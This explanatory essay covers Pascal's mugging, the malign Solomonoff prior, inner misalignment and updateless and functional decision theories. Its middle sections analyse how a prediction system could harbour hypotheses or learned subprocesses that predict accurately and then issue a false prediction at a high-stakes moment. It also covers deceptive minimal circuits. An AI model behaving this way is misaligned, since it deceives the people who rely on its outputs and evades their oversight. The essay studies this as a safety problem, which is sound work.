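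The name refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that other possible gods would punish that belief, so the infinities cancel. Some of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar reply to the mugger, arguing that he might be just as likely to kill the people after getting the money. But his threat is finite, so the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Any difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else.

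Solomonoff's penalty on complexity doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging, because payoffs can grow faster than the penalty. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, but n bits are enough to write a number as large as 2^n, and a short instruction can turn that number into a payoff of 2^(2^n).

| Extra bits (n) | Weight falls by a factor of | Payoff | Payoff × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
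| 3 | 8 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 2^32 | 2^27, about 134 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,014 |

Making the rest of the mugger's story complicated only delays the problem. If the magic powers take 1,000 bits to describe, the product at n = 9 is a negligible 2^(−497). At n = 10 it is 16,384, and at n = 11 it is 2^1,037.

Yudkowsky was sure that he wouldn't pay, but he couldn't find the mistake in the calculation. A person can refuse anyway, but an AI that runs the calculation has no separate common sense to overrule it. He considered penalizing hypotheses for the time or memory their programs need. That would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

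The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem into an academic journal with *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. This version doesn't need the universal prior, but Pascal makes an avoidable mistake by assigning the same probability to promises of every size. Yudkowsky later complained that the numbers were too small to show the problem he had meant. A complexity penalty can easily push the probability below one in 10^18, but it can't lower the probability fast enough to offset a payoff that grows by repeated exponentiation.

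### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006 with Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, who proved a more damaging result. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. The probabilities may be uncomputable, but some computable function must set a positive lower bound on each of them. If the agent's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning that the utility of every outcome lies within fixed limits.

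The proof numbers all programs and defines B(j) as the largest output of the first j programs, ignoring any that never halt. No computable function f can stay above B, because a program could calculate f of its own number, add one and print the result. For each j, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with all the agent's data so far and then produces an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). One divided by the hypothesis's probability is less than some computable function of j, so B(j) exceeds one divided by the probability infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

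A simple case shows why this makes decisions impossible. Suppose the first hypothesis contributes +1 to the expected utility, the second −1, the third +1, and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and adding the terms in a different order gives different totals. Such terms appear in the calculation for every action, so an agent facing the mugger has no basis for choosing between paying and refusing. More evidence doesn't help, because the troublesome hypotheses are always consistent with it.

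*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. De Blanc thought its most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. Without this assumption the theorem doesn't apply, but expected utility still might not converge. Other ways to avoid the theorem are to have the agent consider fewer hypotheses or to give it an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy.

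### Three escapes and their costs

AIXI already has bounded utility if its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less. For more general utility functions, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also requires continuity, because otherwise there may be no best policy. A drawback of bounded utility is that an agent close to the bound puts little value on further gains. Suppose the value of N happy lives is N / (N + 1 trillion), which never reaches 1. An agent certain of 99 trillion lives has a value of 0.99, and it would not trade them for a 98% chance of a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100) lives.

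In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every theory has some unwelcome consequence of this kind. In their example, God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that one should accept the final ticket, and timid if it implies that one should refuse some trade along the way, because that may mean passing up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

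Philosophers who defend the reckless option call it fanaticism. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell found that the general principles behind two arguments for fanaticism contradict it, while restricted versions support it. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can rationally set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. That is reasonable advice for a person, but someone designing an AI still has to specify what it does in those cases.

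Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the probability that any particular person can do so should be roughly one divided by the number of people affected. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Multiplying N lives by a probability of about 1/N gives the same result for every N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. De Blanc's theorem also does not apply under the penalty, because the probabilities no longer have a computable lower limit.

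Yudkowsky described the drawback in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). The mugger, who now offers to save a googolplex lives, tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the agent still thinks he is lying. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about a googol (10^100) bits of evidence, more than any brain could receive. Later a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The agent rejects them because, if they were true, people alive today could affect a googolplex descendants.

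The penalty is harmless at more ordinary scales. Yudkowsky estimated that about 100 billion humans might determine whether the reachable universe comes to hold 10^80 centuries of life. That gives a prior of about 10^(−68), which 226 bits of evidence can overcome, and human eyes deliver about a million bits per second. With larger numbers, the agent might see strong evidence and pay the mugger while still almost certain that he was lying, because a tiny probability multiplied by a googolplex would still be large enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind unsatisfactory, but he knew of no better prior than one that penalizes both complexity and leverage.

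Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a sensible prior would justify refusing the mugger without a special rule. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts with the example that most people would trust 200 restaurant reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional. Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to charities, using a calculation by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

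Suppose the value of an action has a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates its value at X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Averaging the prior and the estimate according to their reliability gives an expected value of

X / (X² + 1)

Larger claims are therefore worth less. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

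This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the expected value would be X/101, and larger claims would again count for more. The second is that the prior is bell-shaped, which gives values above 10 a probability of less than one in 10^23. The universal prior assigns far more probability to a large number that has a short description. Karnofsky's argument therefore works for someone who already has a good reason to think enormous effects are that rare, and he admitted to having more confidence in his intuitions than in the formula.

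Yudkowsky later regretted coining the phrase "Pascal's mugging", because people had begun to apply it to any charity with very high stakes, even if its chance of success wasn't small. But the original problem remains, and it doesn't require magic. In the philosophical dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

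### Programs with inhabitants

Pascal's mugging depends on very large utilities. Christiano's argument applies even to a system that only predicts, as long as someone uses its predictions to make important decisions.

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano imagined an AI that uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record. The program its designers have in mind would simulate the physical universe, find the camera and print its data. Physics may be simple, but specifying the location of one camera takes many bits. He compared that program with one that simulates a different universe.

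A very short program can run a large universe with simple laws for a very long time, and intelligent life may evolve there. Its inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their world has substantial weight in the universal prior. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they have a reason to influence people who use that prior. They could work out which data those people are probably predicting and reproduce it wherever a simple program would read its output from their world. They would make accurate predictions at first, so that this program gained weight, and could then send a false prediction when an important decision came up.

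Some invented numbers show how this program could be shorter than the intended one.

| Intended program | Bits | Program with inhabitants | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of our universe | 200 | Laws of a simpler universe | 100 |
| Which data to print | 300 | Where to read the output | 50 |
| | | Which data the inhabitants choose to copy | 150 |
| Total | 500 | Total | 300 |

The inhabitants can describe the camera in fewer bits because they consider only data that someone is using for an important decision. They can also concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' world an especially short program. Christiano called this advantage the anthropic update. The intended program starts without this information and must pick the camera out of everything in the universe. In this example, the program with inhabitants has 2^200 times as much weight as the intended one, and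 both fit the data equally well until the false prediction.

The rival program in Steinhardt's argument with Yudkowsky needed extra bits to specify its disastrous decision. Christiano's program doesn't need them, because the betrayal comes from the plans of the program's inhabitants. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule out such a betrayal, because it allows a burst of errors at the worst moment.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu estimated how many bytes each part of a manipulative hypothesis would take. His example of a simple universe was the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have described its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guessed that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 could specify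 which cell to read and when. That makes about 16 bytes in total, and he gave a range of 10 to 1,000. He thought an AI facing an important decision would already have seen at least a million bytes of relevant data.

The 8 bytes for intelligent life is the least secure figure, since nobody has found a starting pattern that produces it. The million bytes is also the size of the data, but the relevant comparison is with the length of the intended program. So Xu's estimate makes it plausible that inhabited universes have short programs but doesn't show that those programs would outweigh the intended one.

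### Attempts to repair the prior

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined possible fixes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, written no later than mid-2017. In her example, people want to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year.

Letting the predictor take into account that someone is using it for an important decision would remove the inhabitants' advantage, but aliens could still build many copies of the predictor, give them the same data and follow it with a manipulative message. Most predictors that had received the data would then receive the message, so the one on Earth should predict it too. Declaring simulations unreal doesn't help, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor called zoos.

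The predictor could instead give more weight to places where decisions affect more of the universe. Someone would then have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about the universe, and the aliens could exploit any mistake. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about this repair.

She also doubted that penalizing slow programs would be enough, because a program could reason about aliens in general terms without simulating them in detail. One commenter objected that such a program would still have to work out what the aliens would send, which might require simulating them in detail. That seems a fair objection to the most elaborate versions of the attack.

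### Could the inhabitants succeed?

Michael Cohen, whose safety research mostly concerns AIXI, raised a different objection in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. He pointed out that a program's output has no effect on the world it simulates, so the inhabitants can't observe which events the program prints, or whether it prints a 0 or a 1 for each one. His example was a small Turing machine with 80 separate rules for output, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who understood everything else about the machine would face 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence wouldn't help them choose. Cohen added that if they believed accurate predictions were keeping their simulation running, making a deliberately false one would be suicidal.

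Christiano replied that none of those simple rules would print a camera's data either. A program that reads one hard drive on Earth needs a long description of where and how to look. He thought it would be easier to describe a signal that a civilization had deliberately made conspicuous, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or producing the most energetic events in its universe. The inhabitants could try many such signals at once. He also argued that they needn't be fully committed, since making the attempt with a probability of 1% would add only about 7 bits to the description. Cohen answered that rational agents don't toss a coin and then act as if they were certain of the result.

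Christiano has the stronger argument on one point, since the intended program also needs many bits to locate its data. But the outcome depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

Another difficulty is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so no one inside a program can calculate it. The blogger nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) what it could mean for the inhabitants to search for worlds where people use it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested using a computable prior instead, one that includes only programs up to a certain length and running time and keeps similar guarantees. But the inhabitants' whole universe would then have to run within the time allowed for one program, while the predictor they want to influence runs all the programs. They would have to guess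 its behaviour without simulating it, just as AIXItl would have to guess the behaviour of its copy.

Others think the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that if civilizations simulate important moments in history millions of times, anyone who seems to be living through one is probably in a simulation. In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, identified three conditions: the AI must prefer simple explanations, have hypotheses that are about its own observations, and be intelligent enough to reason about who might be simulating it. A commenter replied that no such argument would persuade a normal person to stab a relative, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that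 stopped at every conflict would never act, and that allowing some margin would lead it to act on the simulation hypothesis, because that hypothesis would be so much more probable.

### From hypotheses to trained networks

Xu thought the argument might not matter in practice because Solomonoff induction is so hard to compute. Christiano disagreed. His *Better priors as a safety problem* argues that training a neural network also implicitly uses a prior, and that this prior is wrong, so networks need more data and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse. Taylor thought the problem would affect very large networks that reuse parameters in many places, because these could run something like the Game of Life. She reported Christiano's view that networks without such reuse are probably safe, because every step of computation needs its own correctly set parameters.

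The literal argument is unconvincing for present-day networks, because training adjusts parameters step by step instead of comparing all programs, and no network has the computing power to simulate a universe until life evolves. More generally, though, a process that selects whatever predicts well may select something with goals of its own, which predicts well only while that serves those goals. Researchers now call the equivalent problem in trained systems inner misalignment, in which a system learns a goal different from the one its training rewarded.

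Some of the same people worked on both problems. Vladimir Mikulik published a clarification of Christiano's argument in July 2018. The following June, he and Evan Hubinger helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which established the term "inner alignment". In September 2019 Hubinger published *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which LessWrong's list of malign prior arguments includes alongside the essays on Solomonoff induction. It argues that favouring fast programs may not keep out harmful ones. A fast way to solve a task may be to search for a network that solves it, and the search may finish sooner if the network is allowed to be slower. That network could use the extra time to pursue its own goal.

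In 2026 Cohen went further in a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay by the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth. A reader had objected that AIXI does not account for inner alignment because the model assumes the agent has whatever goal its designer chose. Cohen replied that "inner misalignment was first conceptualized in the AIXI framework".

The dates partly support him. Christiano's post appeared about three years before *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Taylor had extended its argument to neural networks by mid-2017. But Christiano was writing about the universal prior, which AIXI uses, not about how AIXI chooses actions. The underlying idea is also older. In November 2007, a month after *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias that natural selection favours organisms that reproduce but produced humans who care about other things. His example, which does not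 draw on AIXI, already described a selection process producing minds with different goals.

Wyeth suggested a closer parallel within AIXI. If a malign hypothesis had enough weight, it could give AIXI a lasting false belief about what produces its rewards. AIXI would still be trying to maximize reward, but from the outside it might look like a system that had learned the wrong goal. Cohen doesn't think inner misalignment is a likely problem in highly advanced agents.

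## From Newcomb's problem to updateless decision theory

Most people who argued about Pascal's mugging assumed that an agent conditions its prior on the evidence and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In 2009 several people on LessWrong began to doubt that an agent should condition before it chooses. They had been discussing cases in which someone predicts the agent's choice, or several people in the same position choose at once. In these cases, an agent that conditions on what it sees can end up with less than one that doesn't.

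### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the predictor guessed that she would take that box alone.

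Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as if it were a piece of news. If the player takes one box, it is 99% likely to be full, so taking it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, counts only the act's causal effects on outcomes. The player can't change what is already in the box. If it is full with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

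The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the two theories to disagree. With these prizes, evidential theorists take one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also examines which theory makes its followers richer. Suppose a theory tells people to take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then expects both with probability q(p). If the small prize is x and the large one z, the average winnings are

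p × x + (1 − q(p)) × z

People do best by never taking both boxes if q(p) always rises faster than the rate x/z as p increases, and by always taking both if it always rises more slowly. If neither holds, choosing at random can be better. So followers of causal decision theory lose out only if the predictor's guesses respond strongly enough to the theory they follow.

Evidential decision theory also seems to give the wrong answer in a case where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential theorist who enjoys smoking gives it up because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though quitting doesn't lower their risk of cancer. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that consistent people must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and not smoke.

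Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ. A causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made its guess, because signing would affect the guess. She would refuse a contract never to smoke, because it couldn't affect the lesion. They want a theory on which people take one box and smoke without needing contracts.

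### Copies and observers

Dai came to the subject differently. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) begins with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, and in the comments Dai mentions his 1997 post about how people would use probabilities once minds could be copied.

In the puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think, on waking, that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

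She can decide how to bet without settling that question. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 80 on tails, for an average gain of 10 cents. If the researchers honour only one ticket per experiment, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 40 on tails, for an average loss of 10 cents. Someone planning on Sunday can work out whether to buy in each case without assigning a probability to "today is Monday".

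*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) expresses the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Armstrong later developed a technical version in *Anthropic Decision Theory*. He found that a few principles are enough to settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified.

Conditioning can also lead people to abandon a better plan they had all agreed on. In 2009 the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh imagined an organizer who tosses a coin and secretly appoints deciders from a group of ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. If the deciders say yes, a charity receives $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they say no, it receives $700 either way. Beforehand, saying yes is worth $550 on average, so all ten agree to say no. But anyone who learns that she is a decider should now think tails 90% likely, which raises the average for yes to $910. Every decider reasons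 this way and says yes, so the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

The deciders in this story do badly because each treats her own appointment as evidence for tails, even though someone would also have been appointed if the coin had landed heads, and would have reasoned the same way. Their arithmetic is correct, and the story involves no copies or predictors.

### Counterfactual mugging

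Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, made the sharpest case against conditioning. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a perfectly honest predictor named Omega says that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
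|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone would want to be a person who pays. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov ruled out the usual reasons to pay anyway. Omega will never return, and the person could not have committed to paying because they didn't know about the game until it was over. In principle people could commit in advance to all such deals, but they would have to foresee every one.

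According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential theorists both refuse to pay. The evidential theorist refuses because she has already conditioned on tails, so she gives heads a probability of zero. Someone named Korff had thought of a similar case before Nesov. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported on it in 2007.

Other commenters invented an anti-mugger, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the anti-mugger appears with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. One reader objected that the anti-mugger no longer matters once Omega has appeared, and asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of a current probability. But dropping the anti-mugger for that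 reason means conditioning on Omega's appearance, and a person who also conditions on the coin landing tails keeps the $100.

A symmetric version removes the gamble. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing.

### Choosing a policy

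In August 2009 Dai combined these ideas in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations. He modeled the world as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places. Choosing an output for a given input therefore determines what happens wherever the program calls the algorithm with that input, including inside any predictor that simulates it. In 2002 Dai had asked Hutter for a way to state objectives about the world itself. He could now write them as preferences about how the world-program runs, though he acknowledged that nobody knew how to translate human preferences into that form.

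People came to call the proposal updateless decision theory. A policy f assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent chooses

f* = arg max(f) Σ(w) P(w) × U(w, f)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, f) is the utility of the way w turns out if the agent follows f. After observing x, the agent does whatever f* assigns to x. P never changes. In Nesov's game there are two worlds with a prior of 1/2 each, and the formula gives $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing, so the agent pays even after it has seen tails.

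In most situations this rule gives the same answers as conditioning. If the agent's action after seeing x matters only in worlds where it sees x, the sum splits into one part for each possible observation, and the agent can maximize each part separately. In the part for x, the weights are the prior probabilities of the worlds where the agent sees x. Conditioning would divide every weight by P(x), which doesn't change which action is best.

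Dai's example was an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best logarithmic score, averaged over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn, predicts red with probability 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule does. The two methods give different answers only when an action matters in worlds where the agent never sees x, usually because someone there has predicted the action.

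Dai's algorithm originally chose the best output for each input separately. In February 2010 he changed it to choose the whole policy at once. Suppose one copy of the agent sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win only if they give different answers. They need a plan that covers both inputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the revised version, in which the algorithm calculates the best policy, f*, before it receives any input and then only has to look up the answer.

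Dai left a large gap in the theory. The agent must know how the world-program would run under each policy, which may require proving hard theorems about a predictor's code. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for such facts, and called building one an open problem.

### A prior that never goes away

Evidence normally makes up for a poor prior, but updateless agents don't have this protection.

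Let the prior probability of heads in Nesov's game be h instead of 1/2. Paying is the better policy if h × $10,000 is more than (1 − h) × $100, which is true when h is above about 1%. An agent with a prior of 2% therefore pays, and one with a prior of 0.5% refuses. Both have seen the coin land tails, and no further evidence about the coin will make them agree on whether to pay.

Solomonoff induction permanently discards a program after one wrong prediction. An updateless agent can ignore such a program only if nothing in it depends on what the agent does now. Otherwise the program keeps its original weight, which depends partly on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. So the prior is not only a starting point for learning but also determines how the agent weighs gains in the world it sees against gains in worlds it has ruled out.

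In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009), Dai asked what such a prior could mean. On the usual view, only one possible world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which. Dai also considered the possibilities that all of them are real and a person is uncertain which one they are in, or that some are more real than others. All these views have the same difficulty. A prior is supposed to describe total ignorance, but anyone who examines a universal prior can work out which universal machine it uses, and Dai asked where that information came from. He leaned towards the view that every possible world is real and the prior measures how much a person cares about each. An arbitrary prior is less of a problem on that view, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

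One reader thought this conceded too much and asked why, if the weights are a matter of taste, people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds, and asked whether the reader would start buying lottery tickets if he became convinced that all worlds are real. The reader replied that wishful thinking had failed whenever he tried it, which is an appeal to past experience and so to induction.

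Dai's reading changes Hume's question without answering it. Instead of asking why the future should resemble the past, one can ask why anyone should care most about worlds in which it does. A person can honestly answer "because I do," but that doesn't help someone designing an AI, who has to choose how much the AI will care about each world.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

When Dai published his proposal, people on LessWrong had been discussing Yudkowsky's unpublished timeless decision theory for some time. One reader of Dai's post asked what everyone thought they were discussing, and Yudkowsky responded within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, an idea that develops Yudkowsky's 2003 argument about copies. A timeless agent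 takes one box because the predictor's model of the agent runs the same computation.

Unlike Dai's theory, timeless decision theory has the agent update on its observations before choosing an action. An agent that follows this rule literally has already ruled out heads when Omega asks for the $100. The LessWrong Wiki lists the theory's answer to the counterfactual mugging as undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky favoured paying if the game repeats.

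Functional decision theory is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares presented to philosophers. Its central idea is subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the Earth will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same sum. Similarly, a good prediction and the act it predicts depend on the same decision function. The agent imagines the function giving a different output, changes everything that depends on that output and holds the rest fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on the function.

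| Theory | What the agent considers | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What this act would cause | Takes both boxes | Smokes | Doesn't pay |
| Evidential | What this act would be evidence for | Takes one box | Refrains | Doesn't pay |
| Functional | What would follow if the decision function had this output | Takes one box | Smokes | Pays |

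The last column refers to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies 99% of the time finds someone dying in the desert. She offers a lift to the city, but only if she believes the person's promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, causal and evidential theorists see no reason to pay. They know this in advance, so they can't make the promise sincerely, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses whole policies, which brings it close to Dai's.

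Academics had come close to these ideas before. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational for people to become disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, and to act on that disposition even when cheating would benefit them more. In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used causal diagrams to argue that much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem was misplaced, because the two sides differ over whether to condition on an act or on an intervention that brings the act about. Functional decision theory moves the intervention from the act to the function that produces it. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed that people should act as they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to act, an idea especially close to updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares name Gauthier, Meacham and Dai among those who had explored similar ideas.

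### Cooperation by proof

When programs can read each other's code, one can sometimes prove how another will behave. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit such a program, but it defects even against a program whose code differs from its own only by a comma.

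LaVictoire and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Christiano, wanted programs that could recognize a cooperative opponent however it was written. Their simplest example, FairBot, looks for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. If they tried to simulate each other, they would never finish.

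Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" for some statement S. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. The code makes A true if B has a proof, and B true if A has a proof. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "A and B". Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

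The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L had a proof. The system could check that proof, so it could prove both L and the fact that L has a proof. Together these would give it a proof of S. By the starting assumption, a proof of S means that S is true. The system has now shown that if L has a proof then S is true, which is L. It has therefore proved L, and since L now has a proof, S follows.

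FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could have earned more by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second test and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this it needs a stronger system, ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against the program that always defects because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. Ordinary arithmetic can't show that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

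The LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev had proved the FairBot result in an unpublished 2012 draft. LaVictoire and colleagues say that philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work. The FairBot result makes part of Yudkowsky's argument about copies exact and extends it to programs that aren't copies. It covers only programs built to search for proofs that the other program will cooperate, and it doesn't show that two intelligent agents would cooperate just because both are rational.

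### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal, which rejected it. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) is based on his report. He calls some of the theory's verdicts "insane". Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Under the theory, they should refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid being targeted.

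Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse, unless the average also includes people whom the blackmailer left alone. He adds a case in which even that wider average doesn't obviously favor functional agents. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have children and be miserable. Schwarz would rather build a causal agent that cares about others, or one that is too proud to give in to blackmail.

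*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a more extreme case with two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes that box, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because a simulation indicated that the person would take the right box, and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns to death. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who know exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

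Abram Demski, who worked on these theories at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the person choosing a policy should count all the cases the set-up allows. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 every time. With a policy of taking the left box, the person loses nothing except in one case in 10^24, when they die, so it is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Another commenter noticed that the right choice depends on what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed no bomb, anyone who sees one knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and an updateless agent takes the right box too.

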